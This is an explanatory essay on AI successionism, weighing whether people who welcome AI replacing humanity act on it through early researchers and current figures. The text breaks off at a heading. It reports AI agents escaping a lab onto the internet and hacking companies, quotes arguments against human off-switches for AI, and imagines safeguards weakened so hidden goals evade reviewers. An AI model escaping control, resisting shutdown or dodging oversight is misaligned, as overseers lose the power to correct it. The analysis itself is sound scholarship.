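# Do people who accept AI replacing humanity try to build hostile AI?

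## What successionism is and what would count as acting on it

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Some AI researchers, company founders and writers hold it openly. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a growing subculture whose members regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people died out. Nobody has a good count of them. Samuel, who went to one of their gatherings in New York, thinks the view is becoming highly influential. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay on opinion among AI workers in San Francisco, thinks it is neither popular nor common. Both could be right, since a small group can have a lot of influence if its members hold powerful positions.

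The worry is that someone who thinks AI should take over from people, and who knows how to build AI, might build one for that purpose. It is hard to tell whether anyone does this unless we first agree on what that person would have to believe and do.

### AGI, alignment and hostile AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build it, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) introduction to the danger from AI. Bensinger and colleagues expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outdoes people at everything, including science and warfare.

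Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. People disagree about how close the fit must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a very low standard in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He would accept an AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if anyone at all survives.

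Unaligned AGI is AGI whose goals do not reliably include human welfare. It can harm people even if neither the system nor its developers are hostile to them. For example, if a company trains an AGI to raise crop yields and the system ends up with the single goal of maximum tonnage, it might clear towns and their residents off the good soil.

Hostile AI is AI that someone builds in order to displace, disempower or kill people. "Hostile" describes the builder's purpose, so an engineer who makes a gentle, cultured machine to take humanity's place has built hostile AI in this sense, even if she bears no grudge against anyone. A deliberate builder intends to create unaligned AGI, while a careless builder creates it unintentionally, through haste, error or doubt about the danger. Both could produce the same machine and the same catastrophe, so only evidence about the builder's intentions can distinguish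 them.

Successionism is easily confused with the view of people who want posthumans to supplant biological humanity but want to become posthumans themselves, through radical enhancement or by uploading their minds. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term draws attention away from this group, which is the larger one in Silicon Valley. Torres doubts that biological humans would last long alongside posthumans, and that may well be so. But people who hope to upload their minds need AI that will help them do it rather than replace them, and Torres describes this group as wanting aligned AI.

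The other related view is "handoverism", which Teslo uses to mean that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that anyone has a better plan, short of not building superintelligence. Handoverism overlaps slightly with successionism because a handover would make AI the dominant intelligence. But its supporters intend it to benefit people, and it would be worthless to them unless the AI were benevolent, so they have strong reason to insist on alignment.

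### Four grades of endorsement

"AI will replace us" can express several attitudes. Four are worth keeping apart, each with an invented sentence to fix it:

1. Expecting replacement: "By the time my grandchildren are old, machines will be running things, whether we like it or not."
2. Not minding it: "If machines take over from us, I won't count it as a loss."
3. Preferring it if the successor is worthy: "If we can make minds wiser than ours and glad to be alive, I'd rather they had the future than we did."
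4. Holding that people have a duty to bring it about: "We owe it to the universe to build what comes next, and then to get out of the way."

The first grade is a forecast, and a person can make it with dread. Teslo quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects humanity to lose control for good and adds that this is not his preferred outcome. Strictly, successionism begins at the second grade. Speakers still move between the grades, and Kulveit (2025) offers a reason in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*: people who work on AI feel a strain between the risks they know about and the work they do, and stories that frame replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable relieve it. Listeners can easily mistake a claim that replacement is inevitable for approval of it.

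Someone who merely does not mind AI replacing humanity has no reason to work toward it. They do have one less reason to be cautious, which could matter if they are already building AGI for other reasons, but they would then be careless rather than trying to make the AI hostile.

People at the third grade prefer that AI replace humanity, but only if the successor meets a condition. A preference need not lead to action. Many people want a distant war to end and do nothing about it, and this preference does not take effect until someone can show that the successor meets the condition. Actual remarks do not always fit a single grade. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear, provided something better took their place, which combines the indifference of the second grade with the condition of the third.

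Only people at the fourth grade appear to have a reason to act. The subculture Samuel describes belongs here, since its members hold that humanity *should* usher in its successor. But that duty doesn't require anyone to start a hostile project this year. Someone could fulfill it by writing essays, funding research on machine consciousness, or waiting until engineers know what they are doing.

Most successionists also care what the successor is like. The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, who uses it for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Whether an AI qualifies depends on its values and on what, if anything, it experiences. A superintelligence that felt nothing and turned the galaxy into identical steel bolts would not qualify, however capable it was. So a person who wants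 a worthy successor must want someone to give an AI particular goals and make sure it keeps them as it grows more powerful.

Building a worthy successor poses nearly the same problem that alignment researchers already face. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows a general way to use present methods to give an AI particular inner goals, or to verify from its behaviour that it has them. If he is right, a botched AGI threatens the successionist's hopes as much as anyone else's, because it would destroy humanity and take the worthy successor's place.

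Samuel reports that successionists think it wrong to align AI with human values. A person can reject human values as the standard and still care a great deal about which values an AI is given, so this view doesn't necessarily imply a preference for unaligned AGI.

A successionist can set the condition so low that almost any superintelligence meets it. Someone who thinks only intelligence matters has little to fear from people who build hostile AI, whether carelessly or deliberately. Kulveit accuses successionists of retreating under criticism to the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then returning to the bold claim that the succession humanity will get by default is good. Only the bold claim gives anyone a reason to welcome an AGI whose goals nobody chose, so how high a successionist sets the bar matters more than how enthusiastic they sound about being replaced.

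### A ladder of acts

This section ranks conduct on a separate scale from beliefs. The acts below run from least to most revealing of a person's intentions.

| Act | Evidence it would take | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for the view | The person's own words, on record and in context, clear enough to grade | A joke, a provocation, a thought experiment |
| Organising | Events, groups or funding whose stated purpose is to spread the view | Curiosity, or a wish to host an argument |
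| Opposing safety rules | Testimony, lobbying or donations against a particular rule, plus a statement that ties the opposition to successionism | Cost, dislike of regulation, rivalry with other countries, doubt about the danger |
| Neglecting safety at work | Records of skipped tests or ignored warnings, plus signs that colleagues without the view took more care | Deadlines, competition, incompetence |
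| Weakening safeguards on purpose | Code changes, logs or messages showing that the person knew what the safeguard was for and meant it to fail | A safeguard that blocked legitimate work, or an authorised test of the defences |
| Starting a project that aims at unaligned AGI | A documented aim, together with staff, money, computing power or working code | A hoax, an art project, or a small misbehaving model that researchers made in order to study it |

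The gathering that Samuel attended is a clear case of organising. Faggella ran it, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and its declared subject was the worthy successor. Attendance, however, is not evidence of agreement, and certainly not of what a guest does at work. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, but so did Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who spoke in favour of keeping AI a tool.

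Acts in the middle of the ladder are the hardest to attribute to successionism. Companies in every industry fight regulation and cut corners on testing without wanting humanity replaced, so a successionist who does the same may also have ordinary motives. The useful question is whether the person would have acted differently without the view. If colleagues who reject successionism signed the same letter or skipped the same test, the view does not explain the act.

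The order also has little to do with how much harm a person could do. The head of a large lab who neglects safety could do far more damage than a hobbyist who announces a plan to end the human era and rents a few computers, but the hobbyist ranks higher because his purpose is plain. Deliberate builders appear only on the last two rungs. An engineer who secretly disables a lab's safeguards so that its AGI will be unaligned counts as one, just as the founder of a project with that aim does.

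An invented case shows how the two scales work together. Petra runs the testing team at an AI company. At a public debate, she says that if the company's machines turn out wiser than people, she will be happy to see them inherit the Earth. The view she expresses is the third grade, and expressing it is speech. She also pays for a monthly discussion group on why humanity should make way for its successors, which puts her on the second rung.

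Later she signs a letter against a bill that would require outside testing of AI models. The stated objection is cost, and forty colleagues who find her opinions repellent sign it too. In the spring she cuts a two-week safety test to four days. According to the records, the sales department had set the launch date, and two other teams also cut their tests. Petra has opposed a safety rule and arguably neglected safety, but nothing yet connects either act with her view. The second rung is therefore still the highest on which she demonstrably acts on successionism.

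Petra's own condition also supports this reading. She wants the machines to inherit the Earth if they are wise, and the test was one of the few ways she had to find out. Shortening it suggests that she was in a hurry, since someone who takes worthiness seriously would have very little reason to do it. But if she had sent a friend even one message saying that she shortened the test so that the model's hidden goals would get past the reviewers, she would be on the fifth rung, and her public remarks about wisdom would look like a cover or a delusion.

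### The proliferation argument

One reason to care whether deliberate builders exist is an argument about what the first group with a safe AGI would have to do. It runs through the opening pages of *AGI Ruin*, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Above a certain level of ability, an unaligned AGI kills everyone, so humanity gets no second try.
2. The means of building AGI spread. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky's rough figure is that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five more can, and weaker and weaker actors follow.
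3. One of these actors will in fact build an unaligned AGI.
4. Restraint by the strongest actors only buys time, unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
5. No weak measure will stop everyone else. It takes a "pivotal act", a single very large intervention, and only a powerful AGI could carry one out.

The conclusion is that whoever first has an aligned AGI must use it to stop the others while there are still few of them. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses the example to show how much power a pivotal act would require.

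The third premise requires somebody to do the fatal thing, and a deliberate builder could be that person. Yudkowsky never mentions deliberate builders there. His recurring example is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he complains, disdain all talk of AGI safety, and his other example is "some eager open-source collaborative". Both are careless builders, who would destroy the world because they did not believe their work could do so.

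Some arithmetic shows how little the third premise depends on malice. Suppose that *n* actors can build AGI and that each independently has a probability *p* of building an unaligned one. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented 5% risk per actor of doing so through carelessness, the chance is 23% for five actors and 92% for fifty. Adding an invented 0.1% risk per actor of doing so deliberately raises the figure for fifty actors by less than half a percentage point. Real actors are not independent, since they copy one another's methods and obey some of the same laws, so the true curve could be flatter or steeper. But with anything like these proportions, the third premise would hold even if nobody built unaligned AGI deliberately.

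Carelessness is also better documented than deliberate building. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got out onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. The episode shows a leading lab losing control of its own systems, as the third premise supposes, without anyone deliberately building hostile AI. It does not bear on the first premise, because the agents did nothing close to killing everyone.

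Other parts of the argument are more open to dispute. In the discussion under *AGI Ruin*, one reader objects that many alignment researchers expect events to unfold more slowly, with smaller disasters as warnings and no project far ahead. Many groups would then share the work of keeping aligned systems ahead of the rest and catching failures early. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly hopes that aligned AIs will stay in the lead and use their lead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. If that worked, an unaligned AGI in someone's basement would still be a crime and a nuisance, but no pivotal act would be needed. Barak thinks the present path does not lead there. MIRI's writers have emphasized the exception in the fourth premise. Bensinger and colleagues say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

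Deliberate builders become important if someone publishes a cheap, reliable method for alignment. Careless builders would mostly adopt it, since none of them wants to die, and the 5% risk from them might fall almost to zero. But the method wouldn't stop people who don't want an aligned machine. With fifty such people and the same invented 0.1% risk from each, a total risk of about 5% would remain.

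## Early researchers who held the view and built AI, 1988 to 2010

Before 2010, at least three researchers argued that machines would or should succeed humanity and also worked on building intelligent machines. Hans Moravec built robots that could find their way around a building. Hugo de Garis worked on hardware for artificial brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to create a superintelligence. Most of what follows is about him because his is the closest known case of the view leading to a project.

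### Hans Moravec

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that humanity's artificial offspring would sweep it aside, and he didn't regard this as a tragedy, because he thought of the machines as descendants. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people ought to give these children every advantage, and bow out when people can no longer contribute. That is the fourth grade of endorsement, a duty to bring replacement about, though he put it gently. He expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement first, funded by taxes on robot-run companies, and he wanted legal limits on the robots' behavior.

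His main technical contribution was the evidence grid, a way for robots to map their surroundings that he developed with Alberto Elfes in the 1980s. The grid divides a room into small cells and records the odds that each cell contains something solid. Each sensor reading multiplies the odds. If a cell starts at even odds, and two independent readings are each four times as likely if the cell is full as if it is empty, the odds become 16 to 1 and the robot steers around it. The US Office of Naval Research paid for much of the early work. In 2003 Moravec co-founded Seegrid, and the supermarket chain Giant Eagle became a major investor. Seegrid's driverless trucks use cameras and the same kind of map to haul pallets through warehouses, and the safety problem for its engineers was how to keep the trucks from hitting people.

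Moravec saw a connection between the trucks and his philosophy. He had argued that sales of simple robots would fund cleverer ones, generation after generation, until some matched people around 2040. By that theory, a pallet truck is a small step toward succession. But engineers with no opinion about succession build pallet trucks too, and customers buy them to save money. Moravec would probably have founded the same company without holding the view, so he stays on the bottom rung of the ladder of acts, speaking in favor of succession.

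### Hugo de Garis

De Garis, an Australian-born researcher, predicted in his book *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects. These would be godlike machines with trillions of times human mental capacity. "Cosmists" would see building them as almost a religious calling, while "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists for fear that artilects would exterminate people. He expected the two sides to fight a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions.

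He considered himself a Cosmist but was uneasy about it. He wrote that the thought of making godlike creatures filled him with religious awe and kept him working, even though he dreaded the consequences. He knew he was helping to cause the problem he was warning about.

His hardware was far from godlike. From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a Japanese telecommunications research institute near Kyoto that funded the CAM-Brain Machine. The machine used reprogrammable chips to evolve small neural networks by testing many variants on a task, keeping and mixing the best ones, and repeating. It was designed to evolve a module of about 1,000 artificial neurons in roughly a second and to run up to 65,000 modules together, for a total of about 65 million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the artificial ones were much cruder.

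A person also had to decide what each evolved module was for and how to connect it to the others. At ten minutes a module, 65,000 modules would take one person more than five years of full-time work. De Garis intended the finished brain to control a robot kitten, but he never got that far.

He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. After some years in Utah, he went to China, where he ran a more modest artificial brain project with Chinese public money, first in Wuhan and then in Xiamen. He retired in 2010. His approach to safety was political rather than technical, because he believed nobody could guarantee how a mind as complex as an artilect would treat people. He wanted the public to debate artilects long before anyone could build one.

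De Garis's case is more troubling than Moravec's. He also held the view at the fourth grade, but he thought the machines might kill everyone and wanted to help build them anyway. However, his funders paid for an artificial brain for a robot kitten, and he expected artilects only decades later. The top rung of the ladder requires a project that aims at unaligned AGI. De Garis is on the bottom rung because of his books and lectures, and his hardware work doesn't move him higher.

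### Yudkowsky's turn to superintelligence

Yudkowsky, who wrote *AGI Ruin*, thinks that AGI built with present methods would kill everyone, but at seventeen he wanted to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. He had borrowed a book by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge from the library and read a sentence about the Singularity, a point in history beyond which nobody can extrapolate. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, he recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In a later essay on the website Read the Sequences, he gave a less dramatic account of the same decision to create the intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which smart machines make smarter ones.

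A few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to a mailing list on 18 November in *Sites* (1996), where he promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. It was "interim" because he didn't claim to know what life was for and expected the superintelligence to find out.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have been motivated by dislike of people. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes him declaring that he has had it with crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease and old age. He wrote this as a member of the Extropian mailing list, where a California-centred movement of technological futurists met. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) accused the movement of wanting to get rid of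 governments, moral strictures and "eventually humanity itself". This is a critic's summary of the whole movement, so it is poor evidence about any one member. Yudkowsky's own texts are much better evidence, and in some ways more alarming.

### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

Yudkowsky later wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. He reconstructs his argument for this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (GreaterWrong, 2008).

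It begins with the possibility that life has no meaning. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V(a)* the value of an action *a* if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of *a* is *p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(a)*. As long as *p* isn't zero, the best action is the one with the highest *V(a)*. So people can always act as if life has a meaning, even when they don't know what it is.

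Philosophers had failed to find the meaning of life in 2,500 years, and Yudkowsky concluded that the problem was too hard for humans and that they should build a mind that could solve it. His answer to the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity was that either doing so was right or nothing was right or wrong, and building the machine wasn't wrong in either case.

Yudkowsky later said the argument had more flaws than he could count. One is that it doesn't depend on the value being zero. If every action in the meaningless case were worth 100, that case would still drop out of the calculation, so the calculation shows only that people can ignore cases in which all actions are equally good. A worse flaw is that he assumed, without noticing, that "right" meant whatever would compel any mind that understood it.

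Without that assumption, the reply to the objector fails, because there is a third possibility, that the machine wipes out humanity and doesn't care that doing so is wrong. An AGI that wants only a bigger harvest could understand ethics perfectly well and still clear the town.

Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his reassembly of these old ideas and can't bear to reread his early writings, but *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) shows what he thought at the time. He wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive better than lies in a mind that keeps rewriting itself. If an AI has some goals that its programmers imposed and others that it reached by reasoning, he argued, the imposed goals have to survive its scrutiny each time it redesigns itself, and any that fail once never come back. He gave an 85% chance that the reasoned goals are certain to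 win beyond some level of intelligence.

He was much less sure that this would be good for people. He admitted that he had once said superintelligences would be ethical without having any idea what "ethical" meant, and without realising that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would force people to upgrade. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said he had no idea of the answers.

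In the same document, he considered whether a superintelligence could end up with goals that humans had programmed into it. He called this totally improbable and incredibly dangerous, and said that nobody must try it. The warning looks very strange next to his later work, because alignment researchers, himself included, have since spent their careers trying to do roughly what he warned against.

### The institute and what it built

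Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how to get a superintelligence built. The central idea was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, he described when he thought this would work. Each gain in intelligence lets the program make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. The program goes on past human ability if each gain is at least as large as the one before, but progress stops if the gains shrink with each round.

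He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He thought a war fought with it could destroy the human race, and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent this. He therefore set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and said 2005 would be better.

Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software. Companies would use it for dull, profitable jobs such as finding bugs, and an industry would grow around it. The final version, the "Last Program", would run on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit institute would coordinate the work, beginning with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen people. Yudkowsky hoped private foundations would fund it at first and Silicon Valley millionaires later.

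He also thought supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, to evade the rules if they passed, and to move the project to Australia or China if necessary. He expected hostile critics to accuse the group of plotting to end humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it". That wording could be taken as an admission, but it reads like a joke at the critics' expense, which is one of the innocent explanations allowed for in the ladder of acts.

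The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000 with money from the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and his wife Sabine. It soon dropped the open-source plan in favour of a private research team. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of his forecasting record, reports that the institute backed Flare, a new programming language whose promoters expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could. The essay also cites an apparent 2001 prediction by Yudkowsky that his small team's AI would pass human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The essay's examples are deliberately unflattering, as it acknowledges, but it is right that this work produced nothing of much use to AI developers. The institute never built a seed AI, and it later became MIRI, the source of some of the bleakest current warnings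 about AGI.

### The change of mind

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer left the machine's morality entirely to the machine. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features a benevolent AI would need and treated hostile or uncaring AI as a real possibility. He published this long work on alignment, or "Friendly AI" as he called it, at most eighteen months after founding the institute.

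This didn't slow him down. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 essays, he says he acknowledged the problem at this stage but didn't feel that failure could really happen. He compares himself to a teenager who agrees that car crashes kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt. Status also made it hard to slow down. Among people who wanted to build AGI, saying "I'm not ready to write code" was humiliating, and he had absorbed that attitude.

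The real break came in late 2002, when he reviewed his 1997 proposals and worked out what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded they would have killed him and everyone else, and that he had avoided changing his mind for six years. He decided he had to stop and say he didn't yet know how to do this.

He still planned to build AGI after 2002, but he no longer believed he could go ahead without first knowing how to make it safe. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes recruiting material from about 2005 in which he was looking for a few brilliant programmers to join an AI project based on a theory he considered much deeper than his published one.

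### Was it an attempt at unaligned AGI?

There is a serious case that the AI Yudkowsky planned was hostile. In 1998 he wanted a machine whose goals no human had chosen, so nothing ensured that human welfare would be among them. He had written that such a machine might take people apart for their atoms, and he went on to plan one. *The Plan to Singularity* defines failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, so a world with a superintelligence and no people would not strictly count as a failure. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this gap, because he added that most supporters would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

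Even so, his view is better described as a mistake about what AGI would value. He wanted a machine that would do the right thing, and he thought any sufficiently intelligent machine would. He accepted human extinction only if it turned out to be right, and he never said he expected or hoped it would. He also feared that nanotechnology could cause human extinction, and he was trying to prevent that.

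Yudkowsky stopped trying to build a superintelligence when he learned that he was wrong and that it wouldn't care about people. He spent the next two decades on the problem he had dismissed, though the reversal hurt his pride and his standing. This is the strongest evidence that he didn't want humanity gone, since someone who did would have welcomed the discovery or at least carried on.

That makes Yudkowsky an unusual kind of careless builder. Most haven't thought about the danger or don't believe in it, but he had described it in writing and had an argument for going ahead anyway.

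He combined the third and fourth grades on the scale of beliefs. He held that people had a duty to create superintelligence, but he favoured replacement only if it was right. Such a condition should make anyone who wants a worthy successor cautious, but it did not do so for him, because he assumed that any superintelligence would meet it. A successionist today who believes that intelligence brings good values has just as little reason to check an AI's values.

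Yudkowsky clearly reached the second rung on the ladder of acts by founding an institute to promote and build superintelligence. His plans for regulators point toward the third, but there was no particular rule to oppose. The fourth, neglecting safety at work, fits his conduct before 2001 fairly well, though he left safety out of a design rather than a laboratory's routine. He omitted alignment because he thought a superintelligence would find the right morality, and he changed his plans when he stopped believing that. The link between belief and behaviour is clearer here than for Moravec or de Garis, although the evidence for it comes partly from Yudkowsky's own account of himself.

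The fairest way to judge Yudkowsky's early plans is by what he knew and wrote at the time. The idea that a smart enough machine will be a good one looks reckless in 2026, partly because he and others spent years explaining what is wrong with it. Hardly anyone was working on alignment in 1998, so Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was not ignoring an established field when he got it wrong. Hindsight can also make readers too kind to him, because he later became the best-known person warning of AI disaster. It is tempting to read concern for human survival back into his early plans, but they contain less of it than his admirers might expect.

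The project is still relevant, even though a handful of people with a new programming language were not going to build a superintelligence by 2010. We can't infer what they wanted from what they were able to build. The same goes for de Garis, whose kitten brain was harmless whatever he hoped it would lead to.

Yudkowsky thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world, but he refused to take comfort in never having had any code to run. He wrote that he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and pull the trigger, and he gave himself no credit for never getting as far as building it.

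## What today's successionists say and what they do

Yudkowsky published his plans for a superintelligence and later a long account of what was wrong with them, so anyone can compare what he said with what he did. The best-known advocates of AI succession in recent years have left less complete records. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has let other people report his view, while the computer scientist Richard Sutton explains his quite freely to journalists. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, started a movement, and Daniel Faggella holds meetings. Page, Sutton and Verdon have also put money or work into technology that could hasten AGI. To judge whether they were acting on the view, we can ask, as in Petra's case, whether they would have done the same thing without it.

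### Larry Page

Most of what the public knows about Page's view comes from two people who heard him defend it, the physicist Max Tegmark and Elon Musk. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes Page and Musk arguing about AI late into the night at a party in Napa Valley. Page saw digital life as the stage that naturally follows biological life in the history of the universe, and he welcomed it. He was nearly certain that things would go well as long as people left digital minds free. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that he looked down on some forms of life merely because they ran on silicon.

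Tegmark dates the party to 18 July 2015, and he is almost certainly right. Musk also put the exchange in 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). The New York Times gave the same year and placed it at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, however, describes Musk and Page arguing at a birthday party in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans, according to Fortune (2023). Isaacson may have the year wrong, or he may be describing an earlier quarrel. Some press reports give 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

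Musk was worried about AI before Page called him a speciesist, though he told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. By July 2015 he had already pledged money for AI safety research, at a conference that Tegmark helped to organise that January. If Isaacson is right, Musk had also tried to talk Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, out of selling it to Google, arguing that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. The insult may still have been what finally led Musk to help start OpenAI.

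Tegmark portrays Page as an optimist who expects things to go well, but Musk remembers him saying something harsher than anything Tegmark reports. In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), a Reuters report, Musk says he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

Tegmark is the better witness. He wrote within two years of the party, and he describes Page warmly despite disagreeing with him. Musk was speaking almost eleven years after the party, in a case where he sought more than $150 billion. He testified that Page had refused to speak to him since Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. Musk's version could still be true. He was one of the two people arguing, and he might be remembering a different conversation.

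If Tegmark's account is accurate, Page was at the third grade of endorsement, preferring a worthy successor, but he took the successor's worthiness for granted. Yudkowsky made nearly the same assumption in 1997. To Page, precautions would seem cruel as well as needless, because he would see restraining a digital mind as enslaving it.

Page's main worry that night was that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia. He also feared that it would lead to a military takeover of AI, which would violate Google's slogan, "Don't be evil". Someone with those worries would probably dislike strict regulation. But Page was talking at a party, not lobbying against any particular rule, so his remarks don't put him on the third rung of the ladder of acts, opposing safety rules.

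Page's most consequential act in the field was to buy DeepMind in 2014, when he was Google's chief executive. Google paid $500 million, according to Fortune. DeepMind would have been an odd choice for someone who wanted hostile AI. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where leading AI researchers discussed safety when many of them still thought the subject alarmist. The conference produced an open letter, eventually signed by more than eight thousand people, that called on the field to build beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Tegmark came to believe that Hassabis wanted AI to be beneficial as well as powerful. Page had therefore bought a company led by someone who took seriously a danger that Page dismissed. He also had an ordinary commercial reason to buy it, because Google's products depend on AI.

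Musk took the other side of the argument at the party, fearing digital successors rather than welcoming them, but he also funded advanced AI and founded his own company, xAI. The judge in the OpenAI case called it "ironic" that he was doing so despite the risks his lawyers wanted to discuss. Knowing which side each man took would not have helped anyone predict who would build advanced AI.

Musk's position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. He may have meant only that this would be an impressive achievement for humanity, and a one-sentence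 post isn't enough to tell.

### Richard Sutton

Sutton has defended the view for more than a decade. He is a researcher at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial, error and reward. Tegmark recalls that at the Puerto Rico conference, Sutton argued passionately for digital utopianism, Tegmark's name for Page's position, to an audience that had come to discuss AI safety. In March 2025 Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

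David A. Price interviewed Richard Sutton for an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay about people Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces the exchange. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He objected to people assuming they should want to control AI. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

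Sutton was giving a conditional answer to a hypothetical question. He didn't say that people are holding the universe back, or that anyone should act as though they were. His answer fits the second grade, not minding replacement, on the condition that the universe would be better off without people. That condition sounds demanding because it would be hard to show. But it protects nobody if the AIs that want people gone are the ones who decide whether it has been met.

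His remark about the button matters more in practice. An engineer who took it literally would leave out the controls that let people stop or correct an AI, and those controls are one of the main defences against an AI whose training has gone wrong. But the comparison with children doesn't quite support leaving them out. Parents who would be horrified by an off switch still spend years teaching their children not to hurt people, and society restrains the adults who never learned. Raising a child well is much closer to aligning an AI than to letting it do as it likes. Children are also born with a capacity for affection and guilt that parents can build on, while an AI may have no such capacity unless its training happens to produce one.

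Sutton's best-known technical work favours neither friendly nor hostile AI. In the 1980s he developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. Suppose a program playing a game predicts 10 more points from its current position. It makes a move, scores 2 points, and then predicts 9 more. The error is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, so the earlier position was worth slightly more than the program had estimated. The program raises that estimate a little, and over many games it learns to choose moves that lead to valuable positions.

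A designer can reward a program for winning at backgammon or for crashing other people's computers, and the same arithmetic will improve it at either. Alignment researchers worry about the choice of reward because it is easy to reward something slightly different from what the designer wants.

In 2023 Sutton joined Keen Technologies, a small company that the games programmer John Carmack had founded to build AGI. Most leading AI companies also want to build AGI, and very few of their employees share Sutton's opinions about human DNA. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore is scathing about the cheerful apocalyptics but allows that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at big technology firms or design their models. Sutton's interviews put him on the bottom rung, speaking for the view. His research doesn't move him higher, because someone who hoped that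 people would last forever could have done the same work.

### Guillaume Verdon

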